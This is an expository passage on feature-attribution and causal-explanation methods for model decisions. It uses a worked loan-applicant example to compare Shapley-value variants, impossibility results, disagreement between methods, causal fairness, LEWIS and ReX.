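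Rozenfeld replies that impossible inputs are a practical problem, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly, and that developers can often reduce it. He thinks the fault in conditional values is more basic. He shows that, with two features, conditional values average two calculations that assume opposite causal directions. For Model B, crediting the job first, as though jobs cause savings, gives the job −0.5 and savings 0. Crediting savings first, as though savings cause jobs, gives savings −0.3 and the job −0.2. The averages are −0.35 for the job and −0.15 for savings, the same as the conditional values above. One of the two calculations therefore assumes a causal direction that is false in the loan example.

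Conditional values also change when someone adds a column that the model ignores. Kumar and colleagues prove this for duplicated features. Suppose the lender using Model B records savings twice, in two identical columns. The job's conditional score changes from −0.35 to −0.30, and each savings column gets −0.10. Savings now get −0.20 in total instead of −0.15, although Model B still ignores them. The marginal scores stay at −0.5 for the job and 0 for each savings column.

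Kumar and colleagues regard the choice as a catch-22, since conditional values require a model of how all the features relate and marginal values require unrealistic inputs. Others, whom Rozenfeld cites, recommend marginal values for explaining a model and conditional values for exploring relationships in the data. This is sensible for questions about the program, where marginal values are the better default, together with a check that the filled-in inputs could occur. In the loan example they could, since 10 applicants in 100 have only a job and 10 have only savings. Neither kind of value is enough to answer a question about the applicant's life.

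### An impossibility theorem

A lender who has chosen marginal values may want to know whether slightly more savings would raise or lower an applicant's result. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the score may be no help at all. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over some reference group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

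The theorem compares two ways the output might respond when one feature changes within a small range around the applicant's value, such as rising and falling. A user tries to tell from the scores which is true, using any rule she likes. Her worst-case chance of being right across all models whose output rises, plus her worst-case chance across all models whose output falls, is at most 1. She could do equally well by tossing a coin, which has a 0.5 chance of being right in each case.

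Bilodeau and colleagues make two main assumptions. First, the feature can take values outside the small range, and some members of the reference group have such values. Second, the model comes from a class rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with simple, piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

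An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose applicants are equally likely to have savings of €0, €1,000, €2,000, €3,000 or €4,000, and one applicant has €2,000. Because savings are the only feature, completeness requires the score for savings to equal this applicant's result minus the average result.

| Model's result | €0 | €1,000 | €2,000 | €3,000 | €4,000 | Average | Her score for savings |
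|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with savings | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Falls with savings | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rises, then drops to 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.2 |

Her score is the same under the first two models, but an extra €1,000 would help her under one and hurt her under the other. A score of 0 also doesn't mean that savings have no effect. The first and third models produce the same output for anyone with between €1,000 and €3,000, but her score differs between them because completeness makes it depend on their outputs for people with €4,000, who are very different from her.

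The theorem is about the worst case, so scores could still be informative about the models people use. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. They used the scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and the plain gradient, which measures how fast the output changes at the applicant's own values, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

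The theorem concerns what a user can infer from the scores of a single attribution method, whether or not another method agrees with it. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable properties, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. But SHAP and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness and linearity.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. One of their examples tests whether changing any of ten features by 5% changes the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time and never produce a false alarm. For the loan form, three runs besides the original would be enough to show that Model C's output changes only if both entries change.

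### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision.

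Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. For a neural network trained on data about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German loan data, which has 20 features instead of seven. For a model that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

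For images, agreement between methods varied with the size of the regions they scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole patches, and their rankings had a correlation of about 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change at the applicant's own values, while integrated gradients divides the difference between the model's outputs for her and for a reference input among the features. But practitioners have no good way to choose between methods. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they said they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know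 what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree about them. This may make explanations less confusing, but agreement is weak evidence that they answer the right question. For Model C, the marginal and conditional values are both −0.2 for each entry, but neither set of values shows that changing just one entry would not have helped.

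### A checklist for reporting scores

In their survey, Sarpong and Commey suggest checking that two methods explain the same output in terms of the same features before concluding that they disagree. They then suggest comparing the methods' references and treatment of missing features, and after that measuring how much of the difference comes from approximation. They also propose ten things that anyone publishing attribution scores should report, but say the list is not an agreed standard. The right-hand column applies the list to our applicant's marginal scores under Model B.

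| What to report | Our applicant under Model B |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Model B, with approval = 1 and refusal = 0 |
| Features and display | Job entry and savings entry, with plus and minus signs kept |
| Reference | All applicants |
| Treatment of missing features | Drawn from the overall distribution |
| Path, groups or sampling | Every group of entries |
| Principles satisfied | Scores add up to −0.5, and an ignored entry gets 0 |
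| Approximation and randomness | None |
| Sanity check | Switching to Model A moves the −0.5 from job to savings |
| Faithfulness or stability | Changing the job entry reverses the decision, and changing savings does not |
| Known weaknesses | Job and savings are correlated, so the calculation overuses rare combinations |

For larger models, the ninth item calls for a measurement such as a deletion test, which removes the highest-ranked features and records how much the output changes.

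The checklist's fourth item would have exposed the difference between marginal and conditional values. But no item requires stating whether a score concerns an entry on the form or a fact about the person, although the last item could cover this. A lender could complete all ten items for Model A and correctly report a marginal score of 0 for the job. Our applicant might then conclude that finding work would not help her get a loan, when it would have given her a 75% chance of approval.

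## Computing effects when the features influence one another

Under Model A, which uses only savings, our applicant's job gets a marginal score of 0, because that score leaves out the effect of jobs on savings. Including this effect requires a causal model of how the two are related.

Given the arrows of such a model, the lender's records are enough to calculate the average effect of an intervention, provided that the features have no hidden common causes. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, give the standard formula:

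P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(X_S = x_S)) = product over all i not in S of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing directly to it. Without an intervention, the probability of a case is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. An intervention removes from this product the terms for the variables it sets, because their usual causes no longer determine them.

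In the loan example, the full product is P(job) × P(savings | job). Setting everyone's job to "no" removes P(job), and 20% of people would then have savings. Setting everyone's savings to "no" removes P(savings | job), and 50% of people would still have a job, whereas 20% of the people observed to have no savings have one.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use these interventions to fill in the missing entries in the Shapley formula. They define the expected output when only the features in S are known as

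v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The software therefore draws the missing entries from the distribution they would have if someone set the known features to the applicant's values. The expected outputs for our applicant are as follows.

| Known entries | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No job | 0.2 | 0 |
| No savings | 0 | 0.5 |
| No job and no savings | 0 | 0 |

Under Model A, the job lowers the expected output by 0.3 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so its score is −0.15. Savings get the remaining −0.35. Both scores happen to equal the conditional values. Under Model B, which approves everyone with a job, the job gets −0.5 in either order and savings get 0, whereas the conditional method gave savings −0.15.

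The −0.15 is a share of the credit, not the size of an effect. It averages the 0.3 with a 0 from the order in which the applicant's savings are already fixed at zero, so a job could make no difference. To decide whether to look for work, she needs the 75% chance of approval calculated earlier.

Heskes and colleagues also split each score into a direct part, which comes from changing the feature's own entry, and an indirect part, which comes from the resulting change in other features. The job's score of −0.15 under Model A is entirely indirect. Marginal values have no indirect part, so the marginal value of a cause that works only through other features is zero.

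A complete causal graph is rarely available, so Heskes and colleagues ask the user for two simpler things. The first is a causal order, which can put several features in the same group if nobody knows how they affect one another. The second is whether the features in each such group are associated because of a hidden common cause or because they influence one another. If they have a hidden common cause, setting one feature doesn't change the others in the group. If they influence one another, setting one feature changes the others as much as observing its value would change our expectations of them.

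If all features are in one group, the results are the marginal values when the features share a hidden common cause, and the conditional values when they influence one another. But this scheme cannot represent a hidden cause that affects features in different groups. For example, a lender may believe that jobs lead to savings and that rich parents help their children get both. The lender would have to leave out one of these beliefs.

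### Asymmetric Shapley values

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) average only over the orders in which causes come before their effects. Users need to supply only the causal relationships they know, and features with no known order can come in any order. The method fills in missing entries by observation instead of intervention, which makes no difference when job affects savings and comes first in the order.

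| | Job, causal | Savings, causal | Job, asymmetric | Savings, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.15 | −0.35 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Model B | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Model C | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

Model C requires both a job and savings. The asymmetric value of savings is zero, because the applicant is certain to be refused once we know that she has no job. But even with a job, she would have had a 25% chance of being refused for lack of savings.

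Frye and colleagues dropped the principle that two features carrying the same information must receive equal scores. They argue that if one feature causes and completely determines another, a user may want to credit only the cause. They tested this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000. When they placed age, sex, native country and race before the other features, the score for sex rose from fairly small to the largest of all, because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) also defends such asymmetric values, as an "honest" measure of the importance of large sets of features.

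The asymmetric score of a root cause is also easy to interpret, because it is the effect of a single intervention. Under Model A, the job's score of −0.3 is the approval rate if nobody had a job (20%) minus the present rate (50%). The symmetric score of −0.15 does not correspond to any single intervention.

The disadvantage of asymmetric values is that they are unstable. Heskes and colleagues trained neural networks to output 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no inputs is 1. When the inputs are unrelated and both are 0, each gets a value of −1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second changes nothing about the data. The causal values stay at −1/4, but the asymmetric values jump to 0 and −1/2. This happens because the first input alone does not change the expected output, so the second input, which comes last, gets all the credit. In simulations with 100 training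 runs at each arrow strength, the causal values of the two inputs moved apart gradually as the arrow became stronger, while the asymmetric values differed sharply from the start.

Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, find that the same thing can happen whenever features interact. If the output is (2X₁ + 2X₂)² and the two features are independent and vary equally, the second feature in the order gets three times as much credit as the first, where credit is the share of the output's variation a feature explains. This is awkward for a method meant to favour root causes, since immediate causes come later in the order. Kelen and colleagues recommend using asymmetric values with models that add up a separate function of each feature, and prove that these models avoid the problem under certain conditions.

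Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, reject both asymmetric and causal values. They object that asymmetric values never credit a cause for what it achieves in combination with its effects. They also argue that it makes no sense to set a feature to its actual value without the cause that produced it, as causal values do. They propose scoring arrows instead of features. The first objection fits the two-input example well. The second is less convincing because an intervention is supposed to override the usual causes. For example, a thief could empty the account of someone with a job.

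The choice affects explanations in practice. Heskes and colleagues explained a model's predictions of daily bike rentals in Washington for two days in 2012, one in October and one in December. Both days were about 13°C, which is cool for October but warm for December, and the model predicted about 6,100 and 6,200 rentals. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, asymmetric values mostly to season, and causal values to both. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural, but they did not test this on users. They accept that asymmetric values may be better when events follow a clear order in time, because people then tend to blame the root cause. This rule seems reasonable, provided the model's features do not interact much.

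### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Someone investigating whether a protected trait such as sex or race caused a refusal needs to know how the trait is connected to the decision, which a single score cannot show. Four quantities separate the possibilities:

- **Total effect:** the change in the approval rate when an intervention changes the trait for everyone, P(approval | do(x′)) − P(approval | do(x)).
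- **Direct effect:** the change in the approval rate if the trait changes but the facts that it influences stay as they were.
- **Indirect effect:** the change in the approval rate if the trait stays as it was but the facts that it influences become what they would have been with the other value.
- **Spurious effect:** the part of the observed difference between groups that comes from common causes. Despite the name, it is not an effect of the trait, and changing the trait would not remove it.

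Under Model A, a job affects approval only through savings, so the total effect of 0.6 calculated earlier is entirely indirect. Under Model B, approval rates differ by the same amount between people with and without savings, but this difference is entirely spurious because jobs cause both savings and approvals.

Direct and indirect effects do not always add up to the total effect. Under Model C, giving everyone a job raises the approval rate from 0 to 80%. If everyone had a job but only the savings they would have without one, 20% would be approved, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If everyone had the savings that come with a job but no job, nobody would be approved, so the indirect effect is 0. The other 60 points occur only when people have both the job and the savings that come with it, and an auditor should report them separately.

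In the earlier example of employers who prefer men, suppose that half the applicants are men, that 70% of men and 30% of women have jobs, and that sex affects savings only through jobs. Model A then approves 62% of men and 38% of women. The direct effect of sex is 0, and the difference of 24 percentage points is an indirect effect through jobs and savings. Nothing in this example causes a person's sex, so there is no spurious effect. There could be one if the feature were religion, because the region where people grow up may influence both their religion and their chances of finding work.

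### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had her protected trait been different. Formally, for someone with trait a and other recorded features x, and for every decision d and alternative trait a′,

P(D_a = d | a, x) = P(D_a′ = d | a, x)

where D_a′ is the decision that she would have received with trait a′. This property is called counterfactual fairness.

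To check counterfactual fairness for our applicant, we assume that anyone who would have a job as a woman would also have one as a man. Then 30 people in 100 would have a job either way, 40 would have one only as a man, and 30 would not have one either way. Our applicant is a woman without a job, so she belongs to one of the last two groups, and the probability that she would have had a job as a man is 40/70, or 57%. With a job, she would have had savings with probability 75%. Model A would therefore have approved her with probability 43% if she had been a man, but it is certain to refuse her as she is. The model is not counterfactually fair, even though sex is not one of its inputs. A rule that used only facts unaffected by sex would be counterfactually fair, but here sex affects both employment and savings.

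Many people would consider this standard too strict, because it forbids every path from the trait to the decision. Frye and colleagues use a weaker one that allows the trait to act through "resolving variables", facts that someone has judged to be legitimate grounds for a decision. They invented two sets of university admissions data in which women mostly apply to the more competitive department. In one, sex affects admission only through the choice of department, and the university admits 62% of men and 38% of women. In the other, men also benefit from unrecorded referrals, and the figures are 64% and 36%.

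The difference is barely visible in the admission rates. But when Frye and colleagues trained a model on each dataset and calculated asymmetric values with department placed before sex, the value for sex was zero in the first dataset and nonzero in the second. This is useful evidence about the model, but someone must first decide that department is a legitimate ground. If teachers had discouraged women from applying to the easier department, a critic could reasonably reject that decision. Similarly, Model A passes if the lender treats having a job as a resolving variable, but fails if discrimination by employers makes that unacceptable.

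A more basic dispute is whether it makes sense to intervene on race or sex at all. Nobody can change an adult's race in an experiment, and it is unclear what imagining such a change would involve. If a woman applying for this loan had been born male, she might have had a different education, friends and ambitions, and might not have applied. Some also argue that race partly consists of what a causal graph shows as its effects, such as where people live and how others treat them. If so, an arrow from race to neighbourhood misrepresents what race is.

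One reply is to imagine a more limited change. A researcher can send employers the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name, which changes only the sex employers perceive. In the loan example, the arrow from sex to jobs represents only employers' preferences, so the 43% has a clear meaning. It would be much harder to interpret if the arrow also covered upbringing and education. Anyone who reports the effect of a protected trait should therefore say exactly what they imagine changing and when the change happens.

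### What a wrong graph does

All these results depend on arrows that the lender cannot confirm from its records. Kaddour and colleagues illustrate this with a graph in which rain makes the pavement slippery. Reversing the arrows, so that slippery pavement causes rain, fits the same data equally well. In the loan example, the records are exactly symmetrical between jobs and savings, so four different assumptions about their causal relationship fit the records perfectly but lead to different causal Shapley values for our applicant.

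| Assumption | Model A: job | Model A: savings | Model B: job | Model B: savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs lead to savings | −0.15 | −0.35 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Savings lead to jobs | 0 | −0.5 | −0.35 | −0.15 |
| A hidden cause leads to both | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Each leads to the other | −0.15 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.15 |

If the lender wrongly assumed that savings lead to jobs, perhaps because people with savings can look for work for longer, it would tell our applicant that her unemployment did not contribute to Model A's refusal. The mistake would be hard to notice, because each pair of scores still adds up to −0.5.

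*Causal SHAP* (2025) uses a causal discovery algorithm to infer its graph from the data, so the user doesn't have to draw one. But no algorithm could choose between the rows of the table from the lender's records alone. Frye and colleagues also warn that the performance of such algorithms varies greatly, and they advise users to include only causal relationships that an expert in the subject has checked.

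Even an expert may be unsure about hidden causes. Suppose that jobs do lead to savings, but parents' wealth may affect both. Of 100 applicants, 50 have no job, and 10 of those 50 have savings. Nobody knows how many of the other 50 would have savings without a job, so if nobody had a job, anywhere from 10 to 60 of the 100 could have savings. The job's score under Model A could therefore be anything from −0.2 to +0.05.

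The range narrows to between −0.15 and 0 if we also assume that having a job never reduces anyone's savings, and that people with jobs would, without them, be at least as likely to have savings as people who are now unemployed. Anyone reporting the score should give this range and both assumptions, and explain that the score is closer to 0 the more the association is due to parents' wealth. They should also give the scores under any other order of the features that an expert considers plausible.

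Similar checks exist for fairness. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) calculates the largest difference that a hidden common cause could make between two models designed to be counterfactually fair. The method assumes that background factors are added to the other influences on each variable. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) derives limits on fairness measures that restrict particular paths in the graph, and uses these limits to train models that stay fair even if the graph leaves out a common cause.

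### Software and computing time

In *shapr*, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed other explanation packages and found that most compute only marginal values. Their own package, shapr, runs in the programming language R and supports all the values discussed here. Version 1.0.8 has three relevant settings.

| Values | `asymmetric` | `causal_ordering` | `confounding` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | FALSE | NULL | TRUE |
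| Conditional | FALSE | NULL | NULL |
| Causal | FALSE | ordered groups of features | TRUE or FALSE for each group |
| Asymmetric, by observation | TRUE | ordered groups of features | NULL |
| Asymmetric, by intervention | TRUE | ordered groups of features | TRUE or FALSE for each group |

For the loan, the causal order would be job, then savings. Rerunning the package with the order reversed, or with both features in one group, easily produces the comparison in the previous table. The companion library shaprpy offers the same settings in Python but needs R to run, and Jullum and colleagues describe it as less mature. They know of two other packages that compute these values. One is experimental and had not been maintained for five years. The other always assumes that the features follow a normal distribution, which does not suit yes-or-no entries.

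Computing time grows quickly with the number of features, because each added feature doubles the number of possible groups. Asymmetric values can take less time to compute because they skip groups that contain an effect without its cause. In the bike-rental example, which has seven features, this leaves 20 of the 128 groups. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) proves that in some settings exact asymmetric values are quick to compute even though exact SHAP values are not.

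For models with thousands of inputs, such as measurements of gene activity, *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) instead adapts integrated gradients. As the method moves from the reference input to the actual one, it uses the graph to calculate how much of each feature's change comes from its causes, and credits those causes accordingly. On simulated data with known causal effects, it ranked features about as accurately as causal Shapley values and took minutes instead of hours. But Michiels and colleagues gave both methods the true equations relating the features, so this test does not show how well either would do with a wrong graph.

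## Finding the necessary, sufficient and actual causes of one decision

Shapley values divide the credit for a decision among the features. Our applicant may simply want to know whether the model refused her because she has no job. One way to answer this is to estimate the probability that the decision would have been different if she had been employed. Another is to define what counts as a cause of a single event and check whether her lack of a job fits the definition.

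### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Let x stand for having a job, x′ for not having one, y for approval and y′ for refusal. Two probabilities describe how approval depends on jobs:

- **Probability of necessity**, P(y′_x′ | x, y): among approved applicants with a job, the chance that the model would have refused them without it.
- **Probability of sufficiency**, P(y_x | x′, y′): among refused applicants without a job, the chance that the model would have approved them with one.

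Our applicant has no job and the model refused her, so she needs the probability of sufficiency. Confusingly, the same number is the probability that *lacking* a job was *necessary* for the *refusal*. Anyone who reports one of these probabilities should therefore name both the factor and the outcome.

If a job never lowers anyone's savings, its probability of sufficiency under Model A is 0.75, as calculated earlier, and its probability of necessity is also 0.75. Of the 40 approved applicants with a job, 10 would save anyway and 30 save only with a job, so the probability of necessity is 30/40.

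The two probabilities can be very different, as they are for savings under Model C, which requires both a job and savings.

| | Job: necessity | Job: sufficiency | Savings: necessity | Savings: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

Model C would reject every applicant it now approves if they had no savings. But if the 50 applicants without savings had them, it would approve only the 10 who have a job.

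### Why the records leave a range

Without the assumption that a job never lowers savings, the earlier 75% becomes a range from 75% to 100%, and the same is true of the probability of necessity. To see where the range comes from, let *a* be the number of people in 100 who save whether or not they have a job. Since 80% of people with a job have savings, 80 − *a* people save only with a job. Since 20% of people without a job have savings, 20 − *a* save only without one. That leaves *a* people who never save. Both probabilities then equal

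(80 − *a*) / 80

No group can have fewer than zero members, so *a* lies between 0 and 20, which gives the range.

Neither a larger sample nor an experiment that assigned jobs at random would narrow this range, because *a* depends on what each person would do both with and without a job, and nobody can observe the same person in both situations at once.

Assumptions can narrow this range. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, obtain a single value by assuming that the value a variable would take under one setting of its direct causes is independent of the value it would take under another. In the loan example, this means knowing whether someone would save with a job tells us nothing about whether they would save without one. Then *a* is 80% of 20, or 16, and both probabilities are 0.8.

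Galhotra and Halpern say that their assumption is not appropriate if a hidden factor affects the variable under both settings. Thrift is such a factor, because thrifty people are more likely to save with or without a job. If we assume only that people who save without a job are more likely than others to save with one, then *a* is more than 16 and the probabilities must lie between 0.75 and 0.8, a much narrower range than before.

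### LEWIS

Galhotra and colleagues built their system, LEWIS, around these probabilities, which they call the necessity score and the sufficiency score. A third score is the probability that a person would be approved with one value of an attribute and refused with the other. For having a job, this score is 0.6 under Model A, because 60 people in 100 save only if they have a job.

In one of LEWIS's examples, an applicant, Irrfan, has received a loan. The necessity score of his credit history is 53%, meaning he would have had a 53% chance of refusal with a worse history. If an attribute has more than two values, LEWIS compares every pair of values and reports the largest score. This probably favours attributes with many values, since they have more chances to produce a high score.

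The system does not need the equations of a causal model. It uses records of the algorithm's inputs and decisions, together with a diagram of which attributes influence which. From these it can calculate limits on the probability of necessity:

- **Lower limit:** [P(x, y) + P(x′, y) − P(y | do(x′))] / P(x, y)
- **Upper limit:** [P(y′ | do(x′)) − P(x′, y′)] / P(x, y)

If a limit falls below 0 or above 1, LEWIS uses 0 or 1 instead. For a job under Model A, the lower limit is (0.4 + 0.1 − 0.2)/0.4 = 0.75 and the upper limit is (0.8 − 0.4)/0.4 = 1, as in the previous calculation. The terms with "do" require the diagram because it shows which common causes to adjust for. Swapping x with x′ and y with y′ gives the limits on the probability of sufficiency.

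Galhotra and colleagues also prove that the data determine the exact scores if a higher value of the attribute never turns an approval into a refusal. They call this condition monotonicity. If there are also no common causes, the formula for sufficiency is simple:

[P(y | x) − P(y | x′)] / P(y′ | x′) = (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75

Monotonicity is an assumption about people as well as the algorithm. The lender can run Model A on every possible form to confirm that adding savings never leads to a refusal, but running the model can't confirm that a job never lowers anyone's savings.

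If the user supplies no diagram, LEWIS assumes that there are no common causes, which can make its scores seriously wrong. Model B approves 80% of people with savings and 20% of people without, so the formula would give savings a sufficiency score of 0.75, even though Model B does not use savings. With a diagram in which jobs influence both savings and the decision, LEWIS would compare people with the same job status and correctly give savings a score of 0.

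Galhotra and colleagues tested LEWIS on four real datasets, each covering 1,000 to 48,000 people. On the German loan data, an applicant's checking account status and credit history had sufficiency scores close to 1, while necessity scores were low. Galhotra and colleagues explain that successful applicants usually have several things in their favour, so losing one rarely reverses the decision. In data from COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, additional past crimes were more likely to worsen a Black defendant's score than a white defendant's.

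Nobody knows the true scores for real data, so Galhotra and colleagues judged these results by whether they fitted intuition and earlier research, which shows only that the explanations are plausible. A better test used 10,000 simulated loan applicants, whose data came from known equations, so the true scores were available. LEWIS's estimates were consistently close to them. SHAP gave age and sex scores near 0, although both affected the decision through savings and account status. It is fair to criticise SHAP for this if the question is world-level, but scores near 0 were reasonable at the input level because neither attribute affected the output directly.

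They also tested what happens when monotonicity fails. The estimates stayed within 5% of the true scores as long as fewer than 25% of the people approved with the lower value would have lost approval with the higher one. This tolerance may not hold elsewhere. Suppose that of the 20 people in 100 who save without a job, 5 (exactly 25%) would not save with one. The true probability of sufficiency for a job under Model A would then be 65/80, or 81%, but LEWIS would still estimate 75%.

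### When no single change would have helped

The simple counterfactual test for a cause, often called the "but for" test, fails for Model C's refusal of our applicant, at least at the input level. Changing either entry alone would not have reversed the decision, so by this test neither entry caused it.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of "actual causation", meaning the causes of one particular event, that deals with such cases. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, use its latest version, known as the modified definition. A set of facts X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

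1. The facts and the outcome both occurred.
2. There are other values for X, and a possibly empty set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had had those values and W had stayed at its actual values.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.

Under Model C, changing both entries leads to approval but changing only one does not, so the actual cause is the pair "no job and no savings". Under Model A, the savings entry alone is the actual cause.

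Earlier versions of the definition let W take values that it did not actually have, subject to certain restrictions. Under those versions, we could set the savings entry to "yes", see that the job entry then determines the decision, and conclude that "no job" is a cause by itself. By the same reasoning, "no savings" is also a cause by itself. Under every version, both entries were involved in Model C's refusal, but the versions differ on whether they were two parts of one cause or two separate causes.

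### Responsibility

A cause can be the only reason for an outcome or one of many. The degree of responsibility expresses this as a number:

responsibility = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of facts in the cause and |W| is the number of variables held fixed. We use the smallest total that works. For Model C's refusal, X contains two entries and W is empty, so each entry has a responsibility of 1/2. The earlier versions give the same number, because one other entry has to change before either becomes decisive. Under Model A, savings have a responsibility of 1 and the job has 0. If a lender had ten requirements and an applicant met none, each would have a responsibility of 1/10.

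The responsibility of 1/2 depends only on the rule and on this applicant's form. Responsibility is not a probability or a share of an effect. By contrast, the marginal Shapley value of each entry under Model C was −0.2 because 40% of applicants get approval, and it would change if more people had savings.

The actual cause can also depend on how the model reaches its decision. Suppose the lender runs Model C as a job check, followed by a savings check for anyone who passes. The job check refuses our applicant, so the savings check never runs. In a causal model that includes both checks, W can contain the fact that the savings check did not refuse her. If we hold this fact fixed and change her job entry, she gets the loan, so "no job" is an actual cause by itself and her savings entry is not part of it.

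Chockler and Halpern discuss a well-known example from philosophy with the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Suzy's throw is clearly the cause of the bottle breaking, even though Billy's rock would have broken it if hers had not. The two-stage version of Model C makes the same decisions as the original, so someone who can only submit forms and read the results could not tell which causal account is correct. The account is also not good advice, because with a job and no savings she would have passed the job check and then failed the next one.

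The analysis so far concerns the entries on the form. At the world level, there is a 75% chance that our applicant would save if she had a job. In that case, her lack of a job is the whole cause of Model C's refusal under the modified definition, because with a job she would also have had savings. Otherwise, she would not save even with a job, and the cause is again her lack of a job and her lack of savings together.

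### Causes and explanations

Chockler and Halpern distinguish an explanation of an event from its cause, although people ordinarily treat a cause as an explanation. They define an explanation as a minimal set of facts that would guarantee the outcome in every situation under consideration. At least one of these facts must also be part of an actual cause. "No job" is an explanation of Model C's refusal, since it guarantees a refusal whatever the savings entry. "No savings" is another. The refusal has only one actual cause, which contains both entries.

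Requiring a guarantee in every situation is often too strict, so Chockler and Halpern also define partial explanations, which meet the requirements with at least a stated probability. What counts as an explanation then depends on which situations someone includes. For example, if a program reports "no tumour" for a brain scan, almost any single pixel could count as a good explanation, because tumours are so rare that nearly all scans containing that pixel have no tumour. Chockler and Halpern recommend calculating the probabilities from patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring them to be very close to 1. The explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. Their paper contains no experiments, and they note that existing tools cannot produce explanations of this kind.

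### ReX and minimal sets of pixels

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas in a program called ReX. ReX explains why a model gave a picture a label, such as "bus", by finding a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the label when a fixed value replaces all the others. If the model labels the completely masked picture differently, the masking of these pixels is an actual cause of the missing label.

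An exact search would take far too long for a real picture, so ReX approximates it:

1. Divide the picture at random into four rectangles, and run the model with every combination of them masked.
2. Give responsibility to the rectangles in combinations that keep the label. If two rectangles are enough only together, each gets 1/2.
3. Divide these rectangles again and repeat, keeping any partner visible, until the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have equal responsibility.
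4. Repeat the process from 20 random starting divisions and average the results.
5. Reveal pixels in order of responsibility until the label returns.

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with up to eight other methods on four sets of pictures, using the last step to extract a set of pixels from each method's ranking. For ResNet50, a widely used image model, the extracted pixels made up on average 3.0% to 4.3% of the picture with ReX, 5.1% to 11.2% with LIME, and 66% to 77% with Kernel SHAP. In pictures where the researchers had covered part of the scene with a patch, 97% of ReX's pixels lay outside the patch. ReX took about six seconds per picture.

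Chockler and colleagues describe ReX's explanations as covering 3% to 5% of a picture on average, but the averages were between 14% and 22% for a vision transformer, a newer type of image model. These were still the smallest sets of the methods compared, but LIME did better on a test that reveals pixels in order and records how quickly the model's confidence rises. ReX is designed to find small sets, so their size is better evidence that the search works than that the model relies on those pixels in the full picture.

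### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

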